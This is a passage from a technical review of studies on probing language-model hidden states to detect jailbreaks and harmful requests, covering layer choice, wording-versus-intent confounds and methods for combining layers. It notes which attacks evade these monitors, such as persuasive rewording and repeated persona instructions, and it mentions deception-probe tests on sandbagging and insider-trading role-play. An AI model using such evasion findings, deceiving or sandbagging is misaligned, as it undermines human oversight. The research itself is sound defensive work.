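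A detection rate of 100% at layer 22 is therefore weak evidence that the detector is responding to intent when the rate at layer 0 is also 100%. The plain requests are more informative because they have no jailbreak format for the detector to pick up. Detection of these rose from about half at the first layer to between 88.5% and 99.5% from layer 22 onwards, so the deeper layers made something available that the first did not. This may have been harmful intent or only the topic, since requests about weapons and burglary differ in subject from everyday instructions. The early scores are hard to interpret because Mia and colleagues give no false positive rate for each layer, and a detector that flagged half of all requests at random would also catch about half of the harmful ones.

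On plain requests, Vicuna's detectors peaked at 93.5% and fell to 88.5% at layer 31, the last layer, while Llama-2's stayed at 99.5% from layer 16 onwards. On the "Jailbroken" set, the detectors for all three models did best at layer 13 or 14.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, compared each layer's attention output, before the model adds it to the running sum, with the layer's full hidden state. They used 240 prompts and GPT-J, an open-weight model with 28 layers.

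Their method compresses the data before classifying it. For a given layer, the numbers for all prompts form a three-dimensional array X, indexed by token position i, vector entry j and prompt k. A tensor decomposition approximates this array by a sum of R products:

X(i, j, k) ≈ a₁(i) b₁(j) c₁(k) + … + a_R(i) b_R(j) c_R(k)

The values c₁(k) to c_R(k) then serve as a short description of prompt k, from which an ordinary classifier predicts whether the prompt is a jailbreak. Kadali and Papalexakis report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

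F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares two classifiers, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier.

| GPT-J, F1 in per cent | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 26 | Layer 27 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, random forest | 84.5 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention output, logistic regression | 76.6 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
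| Hidden state, random forest | 67.5 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 90.4 |
| Hidden state, logistic regression | 52.9 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 91.7 |

A random forest using the attention outputs separated jailbreaks fairly well at layer 4 and better at later layers. Logistic regression on the same outputs scored about the same at all depths. The hidden states were much weaker until the last layer, which is the opposite of what Skean and colleagues' results would suggest. The compression may be partly responsible, because a decomposition preserves the largest patterns in the data, which may not be the ones that distinguish attacks. The experiment is also small. In Mamba-2, tested on 400 prompts, the component that corresponds to attention worked best in the middle layers, with a random-forest F1 of 93.5 at layer 32 of 64 and about 81 near the end.

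In a follow-up, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) applied the method to eight models and again found good separation at early depths. They take this as a sign that models encode adversarial intent soon after receiving the input. However, most of the jailbreaks in their data tell the model to adopt a persona, play a role or ignore its safety rules, so a classifier could recognise them by their format. Some of the models had never had safety training, and one had been modified to remove its effects. If separation doesn't require safety training, the classifier probably doesn't rely on a learned tendency to refuse.

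The follow-up also includes a test of a defence, rather than of detection accuracy, on 200 held-out prompts. The defence estimates at each layer the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak, and skips the layers where this exceeds 0.7. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, it stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled replies as successes, and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers stopped 61 of the jailbreaks.

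Kadali and Papalexakis infer that full layer outputs capture more of the computation behind a jailbreak than attention does. But skipping a whole layer also disrupts the model more than skipping attention, and that alone could explain why it stops more attacks. The held-out jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training ones, so the test is weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar attacks. Most of the 22 failures were persona prompts that repeated their instructions throughout the text.

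### Harmfulness and refusal

When a model refuses a blunt harmful request, a detector can flag the request by picking up either a signal that it is harmful or a signal that the model is about to refuse. In a successful jailbreak, the request is still harmful but the model answers it, so a detector that relies on the refusal signal will tend to miss the attack.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues described earlier separate the signals by token position, with harmfulness at the end of the user's text and refusal at the end of the template. They measured each signal layer by layer. For harmfulness, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests into a centre μ₁ and those of answered harmless requests into a centre μ₀. The score of a new prompt at that layer is

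s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score places the prompt nearer the harmful group.

At the last token of the user's text, prompts grouped mainly by harmfulness in every layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused them, starting in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. A detector at the same relative depth could therefore pick up different signals in different models, and even within one model the choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer.

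Other experiments support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template's closing tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and much of the refusal therefore seems to form at those tokens. They also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer such requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed.

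Their steering experiments show that information about harm can influence the answer long before the last layer. In Llama 3, which has 32 layers, adding the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where it made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions. Adding the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where the model refused 100% of them. Both layers are about a third of the way through. The best layer for changing an answer may not be the best one for a probe, because an early change has more layers left in which to take effect.

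The distinction may also explain Zhang and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks resemble harmful prompts in early layers and harmless prompts in later ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreaks and harmless prompts can look alike at the end of the template simply because the model is going to answer both. If so, the resemblance in later layers would reflect the upcoming answer and would not show that the model had lost the information about harm.

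Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard by averaging it over all layers and flagging any prompt with a positive average. Computing the centres takes only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They tested the detector on prompts that had jailbroken each model, and the table gives the share it flagged.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
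| Computer-generated suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Role-play or similar template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Latent Guard did much better on persuasively reworded attacks than Llama Guard 3, a guard model that flagged between 0% and 18% of them, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion could lower the harmfulness score, which was supposed to survive rewording, whereas the other attack methods mostly lowered the refusal score.

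Latent Guard also did fairly well on harmless prompts that look harmful and that the models had wrongly refused, classifying 78.5% to 100% of them as harmless. This is better evidence that it responds to meaning than a high score on blunt requests, because alarming words in a harmless prompt would mislead a detector that relied on vocabulary. The detector averages over all layers, so the result doesn't show which layers were responsible.

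### What remains of the premise

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information about wording can remain in the deeper layers. In BERT, probes could still identify words from a sentence at the last layer. The design of chat models doesn't require them to remove this information before the layers that detectors use.

Suppose a deep hidden state has one entry for alarming wording and another for harmful meaning, each either 0 or 1. If all the harmful training examples are blunt and all the harmless ones are ordinary, the two entries always agree. A probe might then learn the rule

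score = 2 × wording + 2 × meaning − 2

The probe would give blunt harmful requests a probability of 0.88 and ordinary requests 0.12. It would give 0.5 to both a harmful request in harmless wording and a harmless request in alarming wording. The deep layer contained the information needed to distinguish these two cases, but nothing in the training data would make the probe weight that information above wording. Adding an early layer to the detector would duplicate the wording information and would not correct the probe's rule.

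A simple classifier can usually extract a request's meaning more easily from middle-to-late layers than from early ones. In several small chat models, it can also extract at least some information about whether the request is harmful from these layers. The best layer varies with the model, the kind of attack and the token, and is often not the last one. Persuasive rewording can weaken the harmfulness signal, and a classifier trained on any of these layers may still rely on wording.

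## Whether probes read intent or wording

The third premise is that a classifier trained on deeper layers picks up intent. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes trained in the usual way rely on wording. If they are right, the premise fails for those probes, but some of their experiments support the conclusion better than others.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues studied seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained two probes for each. The harmless examples for both probes came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The harmful ones came from BeaverTailsEval for one probe and from ForbiddenQuestions for the other. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes flagged in three collections not used in training: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench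 and AdvBench, which are harmful.

| Model | Trained with BeaverTailsEval: Dolly / HarmBench / AdvBench | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly / HarmBench / AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.4% / 29.5% / 34.2% | 9.4% / 7.5% / 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8% / 16.5% / 21.7% | 10.2% / 0.0% / 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% / 29.0% / 41.7% | 5.8% / 7.5% / 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.4% / 13.0% / 16.7% | 5.4% / 0.5% / 0.4% |
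| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% / 10.5% / 12.1% | 4.8% / 0.5% / 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.0% / 30.5% / 43.4% | 11.0% / 2.0% / 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4% / 21.0% / 36.2% | 5.2% / 2.5% / 6.9% |

Using larger models did not reliably improve detection. The probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught fewer attacks than those for the 8-billion one on both harmful collections.

Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, so a misplaced threshold could explain some of the low recall. But if a probe generally scored harmful prompts higher than ordinary instructions, it would flag a larger share of the harmful prompts at any threshold. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's ordinary instructions, so those nine largely failed to rank harmful prompts higher.

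A misplaced threshold is a more plausible explanation for the other five probes' results. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) measured an AUROC of about 0.81 for a Llama 3.1 8B probe trained without HarmBench prompts. A similar probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) caught only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts at a threshold of 0.5. A probe can therefore rank prompts fairly well and still have recall below one half, at least when it is trained on a wider range of data.

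### Word counts

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which don't use a language model. These classifiers estimate how often each word or short run of words occurs in harmful and in harmless prompts, then combine these estimates to classify a prompt. They were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data.

This shows that wording was enough to tell the two classes apart in these collections, but not that the probes used it. Probes that detected intent could have produced the same results, because wording was a reliable sign of intent in these examples. Testing which one the probes used requires prompts whose wording suggests the wrong intent.

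XSTest can help show whether probes read intent or wording, because its harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) sorted the prompts into eight groups, each pairing one or two types of harmless prompt with their harmful counterparts. It trained classifiers on seven groups and tested them on the eighth, holding out each group in turn. Probes on four models had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73. The probes therefore used information that simple counts did not capture.

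The advantage shrank when Tsatsos tested the classifiers on OR-Bench, a collection that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. The probes' AUROC there was between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms came from wording that sounded harmful. Tsatsos calls this a partial reproduction of the finding by Wang and colleagues.

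The text classifier is also a weak baseline. It was trained on about 400 prompts and has no information about words that don't appear in them, whereas a language model's hidden states reflect that "murder" and "kill" are related. A probe could therefore outperform the text classifier by using such relations between words, without any representation of intent.

### Cleaned and reworded prompts

To separate form from content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts, with Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless examples, and tested them on the cleaned versions. Across four harmful collections and three models, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless.

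GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless content but changing how they gave instructions. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes, trained with Alpaca, recognised as harmless before and after rewording.

| Model | AdvBench: cleaned / reworded | HarmBench: cleaned / reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4% / 82.7% | 24.5% / 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% / 96.0% | 21.0% / 98.0% |
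| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.4% / 99.8% | 36.5% / 100.0% |

The probes mostly failed both the sensitivity test, by giving the same output when bread replaced the bomb in a prompt, and the stability test, by giving a different output when only the phrasing changed. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because each comparison changes one property of a prompt and keeps the others roughly fixed.

However, Wang and colleagues describe the experiment inconsistently. At one point they write that a classifier with a real understanding of harm should do much worse on the cleaned prompts. That would make sense only if "accuracy" meant the share of prompts flagged as harmful, in which case low figures would suggest that the probes work well. But in the rewording experiment they count "harmless" as the right answer, which fits the opposite reading, that low figures are a sign of failure. Their plot of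 the hidden states also fits this reading, because the cleaned and harmful prompts lie close together.

The cleaned prompts may also be less harmless or less natural than their label implies. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" given as an example. After such a swap, a long request may still be suspicious or may become nonsense.

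The rewording experiment did not have GPT-4o reword the harmful prompts as well. If the probes missed most of those reworded prompts, phrasing would clearly be the main cue, but if they still caught most of them, they would be combining phrasing with content. The probes may use content to some extent, since replacing the harmful term changed their verdict on up to about a third of the prompts in the existing results.

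### False alarms on XSTest

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, but the probes still flagged most of the cleaned prompts, which had lost their trigger words, so trigger words alone can't explain both results. XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, so a probe trained to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions might flag them because of their form.

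In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) got a very different result on the same prompts. His probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, rarely flagged XSTest's harmless half. AdvBench consists of commands, such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", so short questions don't resemble its prompts. The difference in false alarms may therefore come more from the training data than from how well either set of probes handles alarming vocabulary.

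### First, middle and last layers

Wang and colleagues compared probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models. They trained all the probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval and tested them on AdvBench.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy, familiar sources | Recall on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | first | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | first | 97.9% | 23.3% |
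| | middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | first | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

They interpret this as the same failure at every depth. That interpretation is fair for the purpose of deployment, since even the best probe missed more than half of the attacks.

In all three models, probes on the middle and last layers had recall 8 to 18 percentage points higher than probes on the first layer. With 500 test prompts, the standard error of each recall figure is about 2 points, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap that appears in all six comparisons. Deeper layers seem to help a probe generalise somewhat, even when the training data does little to encourage this.

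This reading also has a weakness, because Wang and colleagues report no false positive rate for the first and middle layers, and some probes may just flag more prompts of every kind. The middle layer did better than the last in two of the three models, so the results do not favour the last layer over the middle.

Changing the classifier made little difference. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network were also 99% accurate on familiar data but recognised only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. Safety training made little difference either. Wang and colleagues say probes on chat models generalised marginally better than probes on the same models before instruction tuning, but in their figures this holds only for Gemma (34.2% against 33.1%). For Llama and Qwen, probes on the untuned models did better, by 5 and 2 percentage points respectively.

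### What the model can judge when asked

Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No", and their accuracy ranged from 96.5% to 100%. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use this understanding.

The test used the original prompts, which can be classified well from wording alone, so a model could have passed by relying on vocabulary. The cleaned prompts would have been a better test. If the models had classified them as harmless, they would clearly have had the information that the probes got wrong, but if they had classified many as harmful, the labels would be in doubt.

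The question also changes the hidden states that a probe uses, because the model is about to produce a verdict instead of a reply to the prompt. David and Fomin tested whether this helps a probe. They temporarily added a short instruction after the user's text, probed its last token, and then removed the instruction so that it could not affect the reply. They used three models and nine collections containing harmful prompts, and each time tested on a collection they had left out of training.

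| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The figures are changes in AUROC, in hundredths. On HarmBench, Llama improved much more, from about 0.81 to 0.91. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much as "malicious" and "benign", which suggests that classifying matters more than the stated criterion. Since "A" and "B" contain no attack vocabulary, the added words can't be supplying trigger words to the probe. But the added text is itself an instruction with a fixed pattern, and David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness. They show that the same prompt can yield hidden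 states that transfer better to new collections.

### Broader and better-matched training data

If a probe relies on wording because its training data allows it to, one simple remedy is to train it on more sources. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged for testing. He then trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, recall on AdvBench was 90.8%, compared with 41.7% for the better of the two probes by Wang and colleagues. Recall on HarmBench rose less, from 29.0% to 42.8%, and the false positive rate on Dolly fell from 14% to 0.4%. The studies differ in other ways, such as the type of classifier, but both used the last layer of the same model. Narrow training data probably caused a large part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

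Broader data did not remove the problem. In Fomin's tests on Llama, AUROC fell from 0.996 on familiar sources to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. Eleven of his datasets had only one label, so a classifier could predict the label by recognising the dataset. This was easy to do from the hidden states, since a separate probe identified a prompt's source correctly 89% of the time.

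A more direct remedy is to pair each harmful example with a harmless one that closely resembles it. Schwarz first tested a direction found without such pairs, the difference between the average hidden states of 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. He took 70 pairs of requests, each pair on a single topic, and scored each request by how far it lay along this direction. For example, one request in a pair might ask for help deploying a malicious program and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

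The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five models on a broad test, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In these pairs, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. For Llama, they flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

Within a pair, though, the harmful request scored higher about 83% to 93% of the time. The probes detected some of the difference, but their scores varied so much between topics that one pair's harmless request could outscore another pair's harmful one, which made the scores unusable for classifying requests. Even with a new threshold chosen from labelled pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was between 23% and 33%. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried. This showed that the hidden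 states contained the necessary information, but training on the broad data had not taught the original probes to use it.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built matched data on a much larger scale, with up to a million examples for each of six tasks. For harmful requests, they had Claude rewrite requests from public datasets in everyday language and write a harmless twin for each. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and its twin is about "stage money". If a word kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, later pairs used it in the other kind. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, they placed both twins in the same jailbreak template or the same document, so that the surrounding text could not reveal the label.

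They describe a probe's error, 1 − AUROC, with two formulas. With N the size of the model in billions of parameters and D the number of labelled examples:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The first formula gives the error that remains with plenty of examples. The second starts at 0.5, the error from guessing, and falls toward that floor as examples are added. On telling true statements from false ones, Qwen2.5 models had A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. A 7-billion-parameter model would then have a floor of about 0.10 and need about 1,300 examples to get halfway from 0.5 to that floor. The formulas also fitted the harmful-request tasks, with different constants.

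Larger models did help here, unlike in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The results are compatible, because if wording alone separates a probe's training data, the probe can fit that data without using a larger model's finer distinctions. Wu and Wei note that on many public datasets, probes came close to their best performance with only 32 examples.

Matched pairs show that a probe can learn more than trigger words, but they don't guarantee that it will transfer to other datasets. Wu and Wei's test pairs came from the same process as their training pairs, and Claude may have written the harmless twins in a subtly different way that counting single words wouldn't reveal. Tsatsos trained probes on the contrasts in XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, where they lost much of their accuracy. He had only 450 training prompts, so probes trained on larger matched collections might do better. The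 threshold would still need checking on new data, because one that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's.

### Control tasks

A high score can also come from the probe itself. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which only take a measurement. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. They proposed control tasks to measure the probe's own contribution, and built them for tasks such as labelling parts of speech.

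One assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and applies it wherever the word occurs. "Usher" might always count as an adverb and "ticket" always as a preposition. The probe then has to learn these pairings from examples. A measure called selectivity compares its results with those on the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe might label "walk" correctly by learning that this word is a verb, without using its role in the sentence. Such a probe would also do well on the control task, so its selectivity would be low.

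*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the control rewards pure memorising and doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper's explanation is that hidden states may contain information that helps with the control task. Since they identify the word, they can help a probe learn any label attached to it.

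For detectors of harmful prompts, the larger problem is that control tasks don't distinguish a probe that detects intent from one that responds only to wording. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property in question, but a probe that flags every prompt containing "bomb" would also be highly selective, because the word is present in the hidden states and occurs with the harmful label far more often than with a random one. High selectivity does rule out memorising by the probe, but the accuracy on held-out prompts in Wang and colleagues had already made that unlikely.

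### Choosing which directions to use

Collecting matched data for every kind of attack is laborious. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept a probe's training examples the same and tried to improve it by restricting the part of the hidden state it can use. They studied a model's deceptive replies rather than users' harmful requests, but the difficulty is the same.

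In the earlier example of a hidden state with one entry for wording and one for meaning, a probe that could use only the meaning entry might learn the rule 4 × meaning − 2 from the same training data. It would also classify disguised attacks and look-alikes correctly. Real hidden states don't have entries labeled "wording" and "meaning", so the problem is to find the directions that represent meaning.

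Yoo and Skapars took candidate directions from principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the training examples vary most, the next is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If v(k) is the k-th component, h the hidden state after rescaling, and S the chosen set of components, the probe's score is

score = b + Σ w(k) (v(k)·h), summed over the components k in S

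They averaged the layer 15 activations of Llama 3.1 8B over the tokens of each reply and kept the top 100 components. They trained on 231 replies from role-play scenarios in which the model had a chance to lie. In one test, the model played a trader and had to decide whether to admit using inside information. In another, on "sandbagging", the model was told to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

| How the probe was built | AUROC, insider trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
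|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Test-domain data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the second row, a search added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved results on labelled examples from the test domain, and stopped after about 15. The probe still learned its weights only from the role-play data, so there was a small set of directions on which that data taught a rule that transferred. Using only the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily did not improve transfer over using the full hidden state. On a third test, where the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, the methods performed similarly.

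The search needs labelled examples, which a defender facing a new attack doesn't have, so it shows what is possible but isn't a practical method. For the third row, Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5 mini examine the replies at the two extremes of each component, describe how they differed, and rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that GPT-5 mini twice rated 6 out of 10, the highest rating it gave. Using these components closed 78% of the gap to the search on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging.

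The descriptions are plausible but not reliable. One component that the search chose for both tests had a rating of only 3, because it seemed to separate talk of medical leave from talk of projects. Either the description missed something or the component helped by accident. Yoo and Skapars also used only one model and one training set, and did not intervene on the hidden states to check what the components do.

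Fomin's experiments suggest that separating useful directions from misleading ones may be harder with attack prompts. He removed the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from, hoping that the probe would rely on signs of an attack instead. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one collection of prompt injections and fell by 34 on another. Some of the directions that identified a dataset evidently also helped identify attacks.

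## How detectors combine several layers

The fourth premise is that different layers fail on different attacks, so combining them helps. Suppose probes on two layers each catch 90 out of 100 attacks. If both miss the same ten, combining their verdicts gains nothing. If no attack gets past both probes, a good rule for combining their scores could bring recall close to 100%. Recall figures for separate layers, such as those from Mia and colleagues, don't distinguish the two cases, because they don't show which attacks each layer missed.

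A researcher can test the premise by comparing the combined detector with the best single layer, using the same training data, test prompts and false positive rate for both. The researcher should choose that layer using separate validation data, not the test results.

### Four rules for combining layers

Suppose a detector uses K layers and the probe on layer l gives a prompt the score s(l). The simplest rule is to take the average:

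s = [s(1) + … + s(K)] / K

Averaging the layers' scores makes sense only if all the layers deserve equal weight and their scores are on the same scale. It fails when an attack is visible at only one layer. If one layer scores 0.9 and five others score 0.1 each, the average is 0.23, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the attack.

The maximum would catch this attack:

s = the largest of s(1), …, s(K)

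This rule assumes that a high score from any layer is trustworthy. If one layer's probe reacts to alarming words, it can cause a false alarm on a look-alike prompt even if all the others score the prompt correctly.

A third option is to train a second classifier, often a logistic regression, that gives each layer's score its own weight:

s = a(1) s(1) + … + a(K) s(K) + b

The designer of a rule that combines probe scores should train it on prompts that the probes have not seen. Otherwise, the rule may give too much weight to whichever probe has best memorised its training examples. The rule also assumes that the layers that worked on known attacks will work on new ones. When layers almost always agree, the weights can become arbitrary. If two layers give identical scores on every training prompt, weights of (1, 0) and (5, −4) produce the same results on those prompts. On an unusual prompt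 where the layers score 0.6 and 0.9, the first pair of weights gives 0.6 and the second gives −0.6.

The last rule skips the separate scores. It joins the hidden states end to end and trains one classifier on the result:

s = w(1)·h(1) + … + w(K)·h(K) + b

A linear classifier that reads six layers together, with 4,096 entries per layer, has 24,577 adjustable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on one layer. Averaging the raw scores of one linear probe per layer gives a classifier of the same form, but each layer's weights are trained separately.

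Training the weights together allows the classifier to use differences between layers. Because a hidden state is a running sum, h(20) − h(10) is what layers 11 to 20 added. A classifier with weights w on layer 20 and −w on layer 10 responds only to that addition, so it could in principle cancel out wording information from the early layers. However, if wording and harm always agree in the training data, training does not favor these weights. The additional weights also give the classifier more ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

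### Why neighbouring layers add little

Averaging works best when the layers make unrelated errors. Suppose each layer's score varies around its correct value with variance σ², and the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ. The sum of K scores then has variance Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

σ² [1/K + (1 − 1/K) ρ]

With six layers, the variance falls to 0.92σ² if ρ is 0.9 and to 0.42σ² if ρ is 0.3. Adding more layers helps little when the correlation is high, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ². At ρ = 0.9, even 32 layers only reduce it to 0.90σ².

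The effect on detection can be small too. If a layer's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart, that layer alone has an AUROC of about 0.92. Averaging the scores of six such layers raises the AUROC to 0.93 at ρ = 0.9 and to 0.99 at ρ = 0.3.

Neighbouring layers probably have highly correlated errors, because each hidden state contains the previous one plus a single layer's additions. Layers further apart should therefore be more useful together. But a more distant layer may also be worse, and the formula assumes all layers are equally good. Suppose two layers separate harmful from harmless prompts by the same distance, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in one layer and 3 in the other, with a correlation of 0.5. The average then has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the better layer would separate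 the prompts more reliably on its own.

The formula also covers only errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If the probes on all six layers have learned to treat "kill" as a sign of harm, they will all score the question about killing a Python process as too harmful, and their average score will be too high as well.

For the maximum, the main cost is false alarms. If each of six independent probes flags 1% of harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of them flags a given harmless prompt is

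1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

Among 100,000 harmless prompts, that means about 5,900 false alarms instead of 1,000. Probes on layers of the same model are not independent, so the real rate will usually lie between 1% and 5.9%. If they were independent, keeping the combined rate at 1% would require a threshold at which each probe flags only 0.17% of harmless prompts, so each would catch fewer attacks. None of the four systems discussed below uses the maximum across layers.

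### Similarity to refusal words

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of refusal in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They compared the models' hidden states with a fixed list of words instead of training a probe.

To build the list, the researchers collected words that often appeared when a model refused harmful requests, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then applied the model's unembedding matrix W to the last token's hidden state at each layer. The model normally uses this matrix only after its final layer, to turn a hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying it at an earlier layer gives a rough idea of which tokens the hidden state makes more likely. The researchers added any new refusal-related tokens that scored among a layer's top five.

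The refusal vector r has a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The score at layer l is the cosine similarity

F(l) = cos(W h(l), r)

The paper's list of 20 tokens includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal", so the score may respond to a dangerous subject as well as to an upcoming refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that these are separate signals.

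To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran a few safe and unsafe prompts through the model and calculated how much higher F(l) was, on average, for the unsafe ones. They then kept the range from the first to the last layer at which this difference was larger than at the final layer. In one version of LLaVA, the range was layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under F over that range:

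s = Σ [F(l) + F(l+1)] / 2, summed over l = 16 to 28

This is the sum of the 14 values, with the first and last given half weight, so it ranks prompts much as a plain average would.

The tests covered three models and four sets of prompts, two with text only and two with images. The detector's mean AUROC was 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL, compared with 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72 for the best of seven other methods. Its AUROC was lower on XSTest, between 0.76 and 0.87, where some harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. In the two image tests, the harmful examples came from attack collections and the harmless ones from a general test of visual skills, so differences in style may have made the two groups easier to separate.

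In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed which layers they included in the sum. FigTxt and FigImg contain text and image versions, respectively, of the same kind of jailbreak, and MM-SafetyBench contains several kinds of harmful prompts with images.

| Layers in the sum | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the selected range | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| All | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
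| Selected range only | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

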